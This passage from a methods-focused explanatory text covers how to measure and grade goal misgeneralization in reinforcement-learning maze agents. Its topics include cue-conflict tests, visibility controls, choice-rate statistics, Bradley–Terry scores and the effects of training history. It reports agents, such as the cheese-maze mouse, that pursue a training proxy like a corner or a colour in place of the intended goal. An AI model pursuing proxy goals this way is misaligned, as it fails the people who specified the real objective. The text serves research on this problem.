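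Visibility can also affect what a network learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it. They trained a ResNet-18 network on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the right label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the larger object. It still relied too heavily on a larger circle when the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's. A mouse might similarly learn to pursue yellow things because colour survives the shrinking better than shape does. That would be a real preference, and making the test objects equally visible would not remove it.

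### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add two objections to the cue-conflict images. The textures also carry colour and fragments of outline, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their alternative is to suppress one kind of information at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and for local shape they used a 6-by-6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

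| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But shuffling the pieces of a picture also adds artificial edges between them. The basic ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 7% when they shuffled the pieces in an 8-by-8 grid, and to 54% when they drew only the edges from the shuffled grid onto an intact picture. The edges therefore cause a good part of the loss, though not all of it.

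It is also hard to compare the columns, because shuffling may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

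1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures),

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the shapes, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

This reverses the finding of Burgert and colleagues, but matching the damage may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion and used a different blur. Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion even at the example settings they tried before matching. The result evidently depends on how researchers remove each cue.

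Suppression and forced choice can also disagree without either being wrong. A classifier that uses texture whenever it can and shape otherwise will choose texture in every conflict but lose hardly any accuracy when the texture is removed. Suppression measures how much an agent's success depends on a cue when the other cues are still there. A forced choice can't measure this, but it shows which cue the agent follows when two conflict, which suppression never tests. A study of goal misgeneralization therefore needs a forced choice, and suppression can help check whether the agent was able to pursue either goal.

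A forced-choice ratio also does not show how well a classifier recognizes the cues. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet label, they recognized the shape in only 4% of the original cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues therefore made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, and CNNs recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new pictures and scoring method.

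Kim and colleagues regard this as a more precise measure of preference, but the new pictures never make the network choose between a shape and a texture. The measure is closer to comparing two single-target tests, so it doesn't show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict.

### Checking what the agent can see

An experimenter can check whether an object is visible by counting the pixels that differ from the background in the downscaled image the network receives. Single-target controls then show whether the agent responds to the object. The experimenter should compare arrival times in these controls with those for an invisible object on the same square, because an agent that searches efficiently might reach an object quickly without seeing it.

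The two objects should also stand out equally from the background, which pure colours alone don't guarantee. On black, a yellow pixel differs from the background by 255 in two channels and a red pixel in only one, so yellow has twice the total contrast. On mid-grey, with a value of 128 in each channel, every pure colour differs from the background by 127 or 128 in all three. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried grey backgrounds, the difference between the red and green lines disappeared, but many more agents lost competence, so the experimenter should recheck episode lengths after such a change. The objects should also cover about the same number of pixels after shrinking.

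A single pair of objects can't separate the possible explanations, so the experimenter needs several variants of each object. For a mouse trained on a yellow line, the experimenter could offer the yellow gem against red, magenta, green and cyan lines on a black background. Magenta is red plus blue, and cyan is green plus blue. If the mouse takes the green and cyan lines but rejects the red and magenta ones, it is probably reading the green channel. If it takes all four, it is probably following shape, and if it rejects all four, it may want yellow. The gem needs variants too, because a mouse might like or dislike its shape. Results from one set of objects may not apply to another. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced choices more than colour did.

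The experimenter also has to repeat the test with many seeds and report each agent separately. If half the agents always take the gem and half always take the line, the average of 50% describes none of them. With five seeds, there is a 33% chance of missing a preference that one agent in five would have. Competence can also vary widely between seeds. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from about 26% to 67% on an 8-by-8 grid for agents that differed only in their seed. Each agent therefore needs its own detection tests, because one agent may be able to find both objects while another with the same training set-up can't.

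## Turning choices into a graded preference

Once the experimenter knows that an agent can see and reach both targets, the result of a two-target test is a count of how often the agent chose each one. Turning these counts into a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one target requires further steps, each of which relies on an assumption that can fail.

### From counts to a choice rate

The mouse in Langosco and colleagues' study took the yellow gem over the red line in 91 of 102 episodes (89%). The range of 83% to 95% given earlier comes from the quickest estimate of sampling error, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly near 0% and 100%. If a mouse took the gem in 20 out of 20 episodes, the formula would put the true rate at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

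The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. It includes every true rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/n) of r. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 gems out of 20, and from about 82% to 94% for 91 out of 102. If the 102 includes the episodes that the researchers excluded because the line was in the way, the rate comes from fewer choices and the second interval should be wider.

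### Correcting for incidental contact

Some of the recorded choices are accidents, like the 20% or so that Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured with an invisible object. Suppose that a mouse heads for the gem in a share q of episodes and for the line in the rest, and that in either case it touches the other object first with probability c. The share of episodes that end at the gem is then

p = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c,

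which gives

q = (p − c) / (1 − 2c).

With c = 0.2, an observed rate of 71% means the mouse headed for the gem 85% of the time. An observed rate of 80% corresponds to 100%, and 50% stays at 50%.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the 71% comes from 100 episodes, its Wilson interval runs from 61% to 79%, and the corrected interval runs from 69% to 98%, even if the experimenter knows c exactly. At c = 0.5 the choice rate would carry no information, because the mouse would touch each object first equally often regardless of which one it was pursuing.

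The formula assumes that accidents are equally likely in both directions. This is plausible if both objects are placed randomly, but not if one tends to lie in a busy corridor or if one target is a corner that is rarely on the way to anything. Let a be the chance of touching the gem by accident on the way to the line, and b the chance of touching the line by accident on the way to the gem. Then q = (p − a)/(1 − a − b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, an observed p of 71% gives a q of 68%. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the same p gives a q of 102%, which is impossible and must come from sampling error or a wrong assumption.

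The experimenter should therefore measure accidents in both directions. A corrected rate still well above 100% suggests that the mouse is avoiding the line. None of this is necessary in a maze with a decision square.

### Why log-odds

A difference of ten percentage points can reflect a small or large change in preference. A mouse that goes from choosing the gem 50% of the time to 60% has moved from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.5 to 1, a change of 0.4 in log-odds. Going from 89% to 99% moves the odds from about 8 to 1 to 99 to 1, a change of 2.5. Percentages obscure this difference because they can't exceed 100%. A mouse that already takes the gem 95% of the time can't gain another ten points, however much more attractive the gem becomes.

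But high log-odds are hard to measure precisely. With 100 episodes, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 if the agent takes the gem 50% of the time and about 1 if it takes the gem 99% of the time. Taking the gem 98, 99 or 100 times gives log-odds of 3.9, 4.6 or infinity. Chess statisticians have the same problem with players who win or lose every game. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, recommends a prior distribution over players' strengths, which keeps the estimates finite. A cruder remedy is to add half an episode to each count, which gives log-odds of 5.3 for 100 out of 100.

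Occasional blunders also limit the scale. If a mouse takes the wrong turning in 2% of episodes for reasons unrelated to the targets, its choice rate can't exceed 98%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 4. For preferences stronger than that, the measured value would mainly reflect how often the mouse blunders.

### Scores for several objects

If an experimenter has many objects to compare, a separate rate for each pair soon becomes unwieldy. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each object a score s and predicts the choice rate from the difference:

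P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The difference between the two objects' scores is thus the log-odds of choosing one over the other. The model takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces work on paired comparisons back to Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Ernst Zermelo in 1928. Researchers call an agent Boltzmann-rational when the model describes its choices.

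Suppose that a mouse has chosen between a yellow gem and a green line, and between the green line and a red line, but has never faced the gem and the red line together. The model fills in the missing pair:

| Pair | Choice rate | Odds | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem over green line | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| Green line over red line | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.4 |
| Gem over red line (predicted) | 92% | 12 to 1 | 2.5 |

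Adding score differences is the same as multiplying odds. The experimenter can then run the third pair to test the prediction. If each rate comes from 100 episodes, sampling error could put the observed rate for the third pair between about 82% and 97%. A rate of 70% would be good evidence that no single set of scores describes this mouse.

Only differences between scores matter, so the experimenter can set any one score to zero. The experimenter can also choose the units. Chess ratings use the same model on a scale where every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. Brown and Young report their agents' preferences on this scale, where the gem is about 430 points above the red line.

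A score difference depends on both how strongly the agent prefers one target and how consistently it acts on that preference. Suppose the gem is worth V_A to the mouse and the line V_B, and the log-odds of choosing the gem are (V_A − V_B)/T, where a higher T means more random behaviour. Doubling both the difference in value and T leaves every choice rate the same. The experimenter can therefore compare score differences within one agent, but a larger difference in another agent may only mean that it behaves less randomly.

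### A term for side bias

Swapping the positions of two objects separates a preference from a layout effect in a single maze, as described earlier. The same idea extends to the whole set of scores. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added a term for order effects to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. In the form that Glickman gives for chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first, it becomes

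log-odds of choosing A = s_A − s_B + (α/2)x.

For chess, x is 1 if A plays white and −1 if A plays black. For a maze, x can be 1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right. α is then the total change in log-odds when A moves from the right to the left.

Suppose a mouse chooses the gem instead of the green line 86% of the time when the gem is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.8 and 0.4. Their average, 1.1, is the preference, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Their difference, 1.4, is α. An experimenter who had only put the gem on the left would have reported odds of 6 to 1.

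An experimenter who has estimated α from several pairs can use it to correct the result for another pair tested in only one arrangement. This works only if the bias is the same for every pair, and Glickman doubts that the corresponding assumption holds in chess. Strong players may be better at exploiting the first move, although the evidence from 11,802 decisive games between masters was inconclusive. Glickman's model replaces α with α₀ + α₁(s_A + s_B)/2, which lets the order effect grow or shrink with the average strength of the pair. In a maze, the effect might well shrink as attraction increases, since a habit of turning left should matter most when neither object attracts the mouse much. The experimenter could check this by testing a few strongly attractive pairs and a few weakly attractive ones in both arrangements.

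### Episodes that end at neither target

So far, each episode has ended at one target or the other. Brown and Young treat "neither" as a third option, a null object that is present in every maze and has a score of zero. They split each three-way result into three pairs by leaving out one outcome at a time and rescaling the other two. Two invented mice show what this adds:

| | Gem | Line | Neither | Gem over line | Gem's score | Line's score |
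|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mouse 2 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 75% | −1.7 | −2.8 |

Both mice prefer the gem by 3 to 1, but Mouse 1 usually chooses a target, while Mouse 2 usually doesn't. The 75% preference rests on 80 choices for Mouse 1 and only 20 for Mouse 2. Rescaling discards this difference in sample size unless the fit gives the smaller sample less weight, so fitting the three counts directly is safer.

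Chess has a third outcome too, and a model that Davidson published in 1970 handles it differently. As Glickman sets it out, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw are proportional to

e^(s_A), e^(s_B) and ν·e^((s_A + s_B)/2),

where ν sets how common draws are. Draws are most likely between equal players. If both players become stronger by the same amount, the chance of a draw stays the same, whereas in the null-object model "neither" becomes rarer as both objects become more attractive. In both models, the odds of a win against a loss don't depend on how common the third outcome is.

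The null object fits better if episodes run out of time because the mouse wants neither target or can't reach them. But a mouse might also run out of time because it wants both and keeps turning back between them, which would be more like a draw. In Glickman's analysis of 19,453 chess games, draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, after accounting for the difference between their ratings. If "neither" is most frequent when both targets are strongly attractive, the experimenter should check the mouse's paths for wavering before giving either target a low score.

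### How many extra steps a preference is worth

Another way to grade a preference is to make the preferred target harder to reach until the mouse chooses each target equally often. The number of extra steps at that point is the *indifference distance*. If the mouse values targets by V·γ^d, as in the earlier discussion of distance, and the rejected target is worth 0.8 of the preferred one, the choices become even after x extra steps, where

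γ^x = 0.8.

With γ = 0.95, x is ln 0.8 / ln 0.95, or about 4.4 steps. A target worth half as much gives 13.5 steps.

On a square grid, any detour between two fixed squares adds an even number of steps, so the experimenter has to interpolate the indifference distance. If the mouse chooses the preferred target 75% of the time with no extra steps, 52% with four and 29% with eight, the log-odds fall in nearly a straight line and cross zero at about 4.4 extra steps. A more erratic mouse would have a flatter line, but it should cross zero at the same place if the extra randomness only shrinks the log-odds. This makes the indifference distance easier to compare between agents than a score difference.

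Converting steps into value requires knowing how much each step reduces the agent's return. Brown and Young trained their agents with γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 for every move before the last. Reaching a target worth V at a distance of d steps then has a value of (V + 2)·γ^(d−1) − 2. If the targets are worth 1 and 0.8, the agent should choose them equally often when the more valuable one is only 1.3 steps farther away. An experimenter who observed this but ignored the step penalty would conclude that the second target was worth 94% of the first. A trained network's choices may also depend on delay differently than its training reward implies, so the figures in the training code are only a starting point.

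Psychologists have been using this kind of trade-off on animals for decades. In the adjusting-delay task that James Mazur introduced in the 1980s, an animal chooses repeatedly between a small reward after a fixed delay and a larger one after a delay that changes with its choices. Cardinal, Daw and colleagues (2002), in *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task*, gave eight rats a lever that delivered one food pellet immediately and another that delivered two pellets later. Trials came in blocks of four:

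1. In two forced trials, the rat had only one lever at a time, so that it experienced both current delays.
2. In two free trials, it could choose either lever.
3. If it chose the larger reward both times, the delay grew by 30%. If it chose the smaller reward both times, the delay shrank by 30%. If it chose each once, the delay stayed the same.

The delay should settle where the rat is indifferent, and the group average looked fairly stable at 10 to 15 seconds. But individual rats' delays varied over most of the permitted range, which eventually ran from 2 to 45 seconds. When the researchers plotted choices against the current delay, the curve was roughly flat, and they found no clear evidence that the rats were responding to the delay. In simulations, a rule that ignored delay and kept a constant preference between the levers could reproduce some of the effects that researchers usually attribute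 to delay.

An adjusting procedure can produce an indifference point for an animal that doesn't care about the delay. The same could happen with a mouse that ignores path length, so the experimenter should plot choices against extra steps and report an indifference distance only if the curve slopes. Plotting this curve is easier with a network than with a rat, because the experimenter can freeze the network's weights so the mouse doesn't learn from earlier trials, then run a fixed set of path lengths in any order.

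Animal experiments also cast doubt on the formula V·γ^d, under which the indifference distance is the same whether the nearer target is 4 steps away or 20. *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats* (Mazur and Biondi, 2009) tested the equivalent prediction for delays, using rewards in ratios of 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 3 to 2, and found that it failed in both species. The longer the delay to the smaller reward, the more extra delay the animals accepted for the larger one, and the effect was stronger for larger ratios. This fits hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls as V/(1 + kd). Under this second formula, with values of 1 and 0.8, the indifference distance would be 4 steps longer when the nearer target is 20 steps away than when it is 4 steps away.

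The evidence is mixed. *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* reports that exponential discounting fitted three monkeys' choices better in 85% of cases, though both formulas usually fitted closely. For a maze agent, measuring the indifference distance at two starting distances would help decide between the formulas.

Experimenters can vary the effort needed to reach a target instead of the delay. *To walk or to fly?* set the amount of flying that starlings had to do for one food reward at 11 levels, and at each level adjusted the amount of walking for the alternative until the birds were indifferent. This produced a curve showing how much walking the birds treated as equivalent to each amount of flying, which the paper compared with the predictions of several theories of what the birds were maximizing. A maze experimenter could similarly balance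 a long straight corridor against a shorter one with many bends to find out which features of a route deter the mouse.

In *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) gave 16 mink access to seven compartments through one-way doors, and made entry harder by raising the load on each door from nothing to 1.25 kg over six weeks. One compartment held a pool of water, and another was left empty to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. The mink spent the most effort on the pool, accepted the heaviest maximum load to reach it, and reduced their visits to it the least as the load rose. These measures show how hard an animal will work for one thing, so they can reveal a strong desire for both members of a pair that a choice rate would miss. For the mouse, a comparable measure is the longest path it will follow to the cheese when the corner is walled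 off, compared with the longest it will follow to that square when it is empty.

### A weak preference or a mixture of firm ones

A choice rate of 70% may reflect one agent's mild preference or the average of several agents that firmly disagree. For example, ten agents would have an overall rate of about 70% if each took the gem 70% of the time, or if seven took it 95% of the time and three took it 12% of the time.

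If each agent runs only once, the two groups produce the same kind of data, a list of single choices of which about 70% are gems, so no statistical method can distinguish them. With 100 episodes per agent, the difference is obvious. In the first group, sampling error gives the agents' rates a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so nearly all of them fall between 60% and 80%. In the second, the standard deviation is about 38 points and no agent's rate is near 70%. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a yellow line included some that chose consistently and some that did not.

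The distinction also changes the confidence interval. If an experimenter treats the second group's 1,000 episodes as independent, the overall rate seems accurate to within 3 percentage points. But as an estimate for agents trained this way in general, the rate is based on only ten agents and could easily be wrong by 25 points.

A single agent can produce the same ambiguity across mazes, which the experimenter can resolve by repeating each maze. If the agent is a network, reading its move probabilities at the decision square is quicker. A network that assigns a probability of 0.7 to moving toward the cheese in one maze has a graded tendency in that maze.

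### When no set of scores fits

Mixtures can also make preferences look contradictory. Suppose that three agents each have a firm ranking:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gem | Green line | Red line |
| 2 | Green line | Red line | Gem |
| 3 | Red line | Gem | Green line |

Of three agents, two choose the gem over the green line, two choose the green line over the red line, and two choose the red line over the gem. The pooled rates form a cycle even though each agent is consistent, so each agent should be scored separately.

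*Transitivity* requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If an agent violates it, no set of scores can fit its preferences. However, when an agent is indifferent between three objects, sampling error alone will produce an apparent cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) about a quarter of the time. A cycle is convincing only if all three preference rates are clearly above 50%.

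Besides transitivity, the Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of choosing A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. An agent that chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 78% has transitive preferences, but the model predicts 92% for the last pair. Brown and Young tested their agents by fitting scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the held-out pairs, and the predicted choice rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the agents' preferences have a consistent order, but weaker evidence for the exact spacing of the scores, since some agents could depart from the model without changing which object they choose more often.

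Choices between two objects may also fail to predict what the agent does when a third is present. The choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, from which one can derive the Bradley–Terry model, implies that a third option doesn't change the ratio between the first two. If a mouse takes a yellow gem and a red line equally often, and a second red line is added, each object should get a third of the choices under Luce's axiom. But if the mouse first chooses between gem and line and then picks one of the lines, the gem will keep half the choices and each line will get a quarter. The mouse will then take the gem twice as often as the original line, although its liking for either object hasn't changed. It would be stranger for the gem's share to rise above half, which would violate *regularity*, the principle that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular.

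Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, show how an extra option can seem to distort a preference. Their starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount sooner. The researchers also trained each bird with one of two inferior "decoys", and the preference between the first two options tended to differ with the decoy. But one decoy also supplied more food than the other, so the birds trained with it were less hungry. When the researchers equalized food intake, they detected no difference, and when they changed intake without a decoy, the preference shifted. Hunger explains most of what they saw, though with only six birds in each decoy group, they could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself.

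A maze network without memory starts every episode in the same state, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But a third object can block the others or make a route look different, and the mouse may touch it by accident. The experimenter can compare mazes containing the third object with the same mazes when that object is invisible to the mouse. If the ratio of choices between the original two objects changes only when the mouse can see the third, the mouse's preference between them depends on what else is on offer.

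## How training history changes the choice

Two agents with the same network and the same final goal can choose differently because their earlier training differed, or because the proxy failed more often in one agent's training than in the other's. Brown and Young studied the first cause by training agents to reach either one coloured shape or two different ones in succession.

### One goal, then another

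They used 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a later analysis they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a *distractor*, an object that earns no reward, bringing the total to 298.

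The test objects included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. There were 24 objects in total, which gave 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 test episodes per pair, or 27,600 in all.

The agents mostly ranked unfamiliar objects consistently, although training gave them no reason to. The Bradley–Terry scores described earlier were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs. Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. The average for "red", for example, covers red objects of all six shapes.

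Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak liking for diamonds. Overall, crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Training on one feature could also make an agent value another feature more or less, even if it had never been rewarded for that other feature. Brown and Young call this *feature confusion*.

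Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents by comparing training histories that differed in a single feature of the first goal. The preferences persisted whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

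When both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on another red shape before the red cross ended up valuing red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they didn't.

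A likely reason is that an agent that already goes to red things will reach a red cross from the start of the second stage, so it already earns the reward and training has little to correct. The training curves fit this explanation. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, but for some histories it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that the experimenter later adds to the light.

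Agents trained on goals with a wider range of features also pursued more of the test objects. Most agents still ignored most objects, so an agent with a narrow training history will often go to neither target in a two-target test.

### Predicting choices from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices without looking at the agent, using only the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network with a handful of hidden (latent) numbers and simulates how training would change them:

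1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The object's own colour and shape get a 1 and everything else gets a 0.
2. Describe the agent by ten weights, w. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ·Sw, where S is a ten-by-ten table called the *saliency matrix*. Its diagonal entries set how readily agents come to value each feature, and the other entries allow for feature confusion.
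3. Turn values into choices. The chances of reaching object A, object B or neither are proportional to e^(v_A), e^(v_B) and 1.
4. Simulate the training. Start all the weights at the same number w₀, then change them in 100 small steps that increase p + τ·h(p). Here p is the chance of reaching the goal when the alternative is reaching nothing, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. The constant τ thus keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. A second stage starts from the weights that the first one left behind.
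5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the error.

All 298 agents share the same S, τ and w₀, which come to 57 adjustable numbers. Each agent's network has 4.8 million.

Step 4 has a simple geometric form when there is no distractor. Every small step moves the weights in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and the steps stop helping once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The weights that give the goal exactly this value form a flat surface, and the direction of movement is perpendicular to it. If training runs to completion, a stage therefore moves the weights to the nearest point on the goal's surface:

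w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v) · Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|²,

where v is the goal's value before the stage. A second stage makes another perpendicular move, from that point to the surface of the second goal.

A small example reproduces the main findings. Suppose that τ is 0.5, so training stops when the goal is worth 2, and that all weights start at zero. Let S have 1 on the diagonal for colours, 2 for shapes, and zeros elsewhere. Each stage then splits the missing value between colour and shape in the ratio of the squares, 1 to 4:

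| Training so far | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.72 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| Red cross only | 0.40 | 0 | 1.60 |

The red cross is already worth 0.4 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 1.6 instead of 2. Red ends up with a higher value than after training on either goal alone, the cross ends up with a lower value than after training on the red cross alone, and the diamond's value does not change. If the experimenter then offers this agent a blue diamond and a blue cross, it will choose the diamond in 58% of the episodes that end at an object, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross. If the two stages are reversed, it will choose the cross in 58% of those episodes. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the two goals would have shared no feature, and the order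 would not have mattered.

In the matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, the strengths corresponding to those squares are 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. If training starts from zero and the entries for feature confusion are included, training on a red cross would put 67% of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond would put only 44% there, consistent with the real agent's preference for red.

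### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared their method with simpler or different versions of it, both on all the agents and in a harder test, in which they fitted each version to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two:

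| Version | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without feature confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

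No method that adds up separate values for colour and shape could get below 0.125 on all agents, even if it were fitted to each agent individually. The full method covers about 89% of the distance from equal chances to that limit, and the version that uses only the last stage covers 67%, so knowing the earlier goal clearly helps.

Knowing the training order hardly helps in the comparison on all agents, where the order-blind version covers 88% of the distance. Brown and Young infer that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their method may not yet describe its effect properly. The choice of training histories probably also contributes to the small difference. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no common feature and 8 trained on the same object twice, so order could matter much for only 40. The gap between the versions with and without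 order was larger in the harder test, where the fit included no two-stage agents.

The full method correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs where the agent had a clear preference. This falls to 79% if the rates include only episodes that ended at an object. The lower figure is the better guide for a two-target test because it gives no credit for predicting how often the agent reaches no object.

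All these agents had the same type of network and training algorithm, and trained in one kind of maze for at most two stages. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per history. The experiments with yellow lines showed that the training seed alone can reverse an agent's preference, so a difference between two agents may not come from their histories, and the averages over dozens of agents are more trustworthy.

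### Why shape won here and colour won before

The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it followed colour where most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Size of objects in the network's input | One to four coloured pixels, if visible at all | Drawn in a square of 16 by 16 pixels |
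| Colours | Yellow fills two colour channels, red only one of them | Red, blue and green each use a single channel |
| Network | Deep, with shortcuts between layers | Three convolutional layers |
| Training | 200 million steps | 3 million steps per stage |
| Comparison | One pair of objects | All pairs of 24 objects |

Object size probably matters, since a network can't learn much about the shape of something that covers four pixels. The colours also favoured the gem in the earlier test, as the experiments on colour channels suggested. The effect of the deeper network and longer training is harder to guess.

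The results may conflict less than they seem. If Brown and Young had tested only the agent trained on a red diamond, they would have concluded that agents prefer colour to shape. A single pair of objects tests only one colour against one shape, and a thin diagonal line may be a weak shape cue. An experimenter could test whether the network matters by training the deeper one on Brown and Young's objects.

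### How far the cheese has to move

Other experiments keep one goal throughout and vary how often, or how far, it departs from its proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of mice with the cheese at random positions in a square region in the top-right corner, increasing the side of the region from 1 to 16 across the series. They tested each mouse with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Mice trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but the mice still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

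This series helps reconcile two descriptions of the cheese-maze mouse. Langosco and colleagues report that their mouse "ignores" the cheese, while the mouse Mini and colleagues studied reached the cheese in 71% of the mazes where it had a choice. The first mouse trained with a region of size 1, so the cheese was always in the corner itself and the mouse never needed to look for it. The second trained with a region of size 5, so it also had to learn to find cheese near the corner, and some of that tendency carried over to other parts of the maze.

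The 71% also includes small mazes, where the cheese is never far from the training region, and any runs in which the mouse visited the corner first. Saying that mice trained in this game "ignore the cheese" or "prefer the cheese" is therefore fair only if the description includes the size of the training region.

In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues instead varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Random placement in 2% of the training levels was enough to produce the large improvement mentioned earlier, and higher percentages helped further. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck, so the improvement doesn't just reflect better play.

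The two series suggest that the location of the exceptions matters as well as their number. With a region of size 5, the cheese was off the corner square in most training mazes, but "go to the top right, then look for cheese" still worked in all of them. In the coin game, only two coins in a hundred were placed at random, but they contradicted "go right" all over the level. The games differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the placement contributed.

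In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of the levels in ordinary training, both in the maze with keys and chests and in the corner maze. About 1% was enough in the dish maze, where training for much longer made the mouse slightly more robust.

They also mapped where the mouse succeeded by keeping the walls and starting square fixed, placing the cheese on a different square in each of 122 mazes, and recording the average reward for each position. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the mouse succeeded with the cheese in more positions. The maps show only one training seed per condition, so the exact pattern may vary between seeds.

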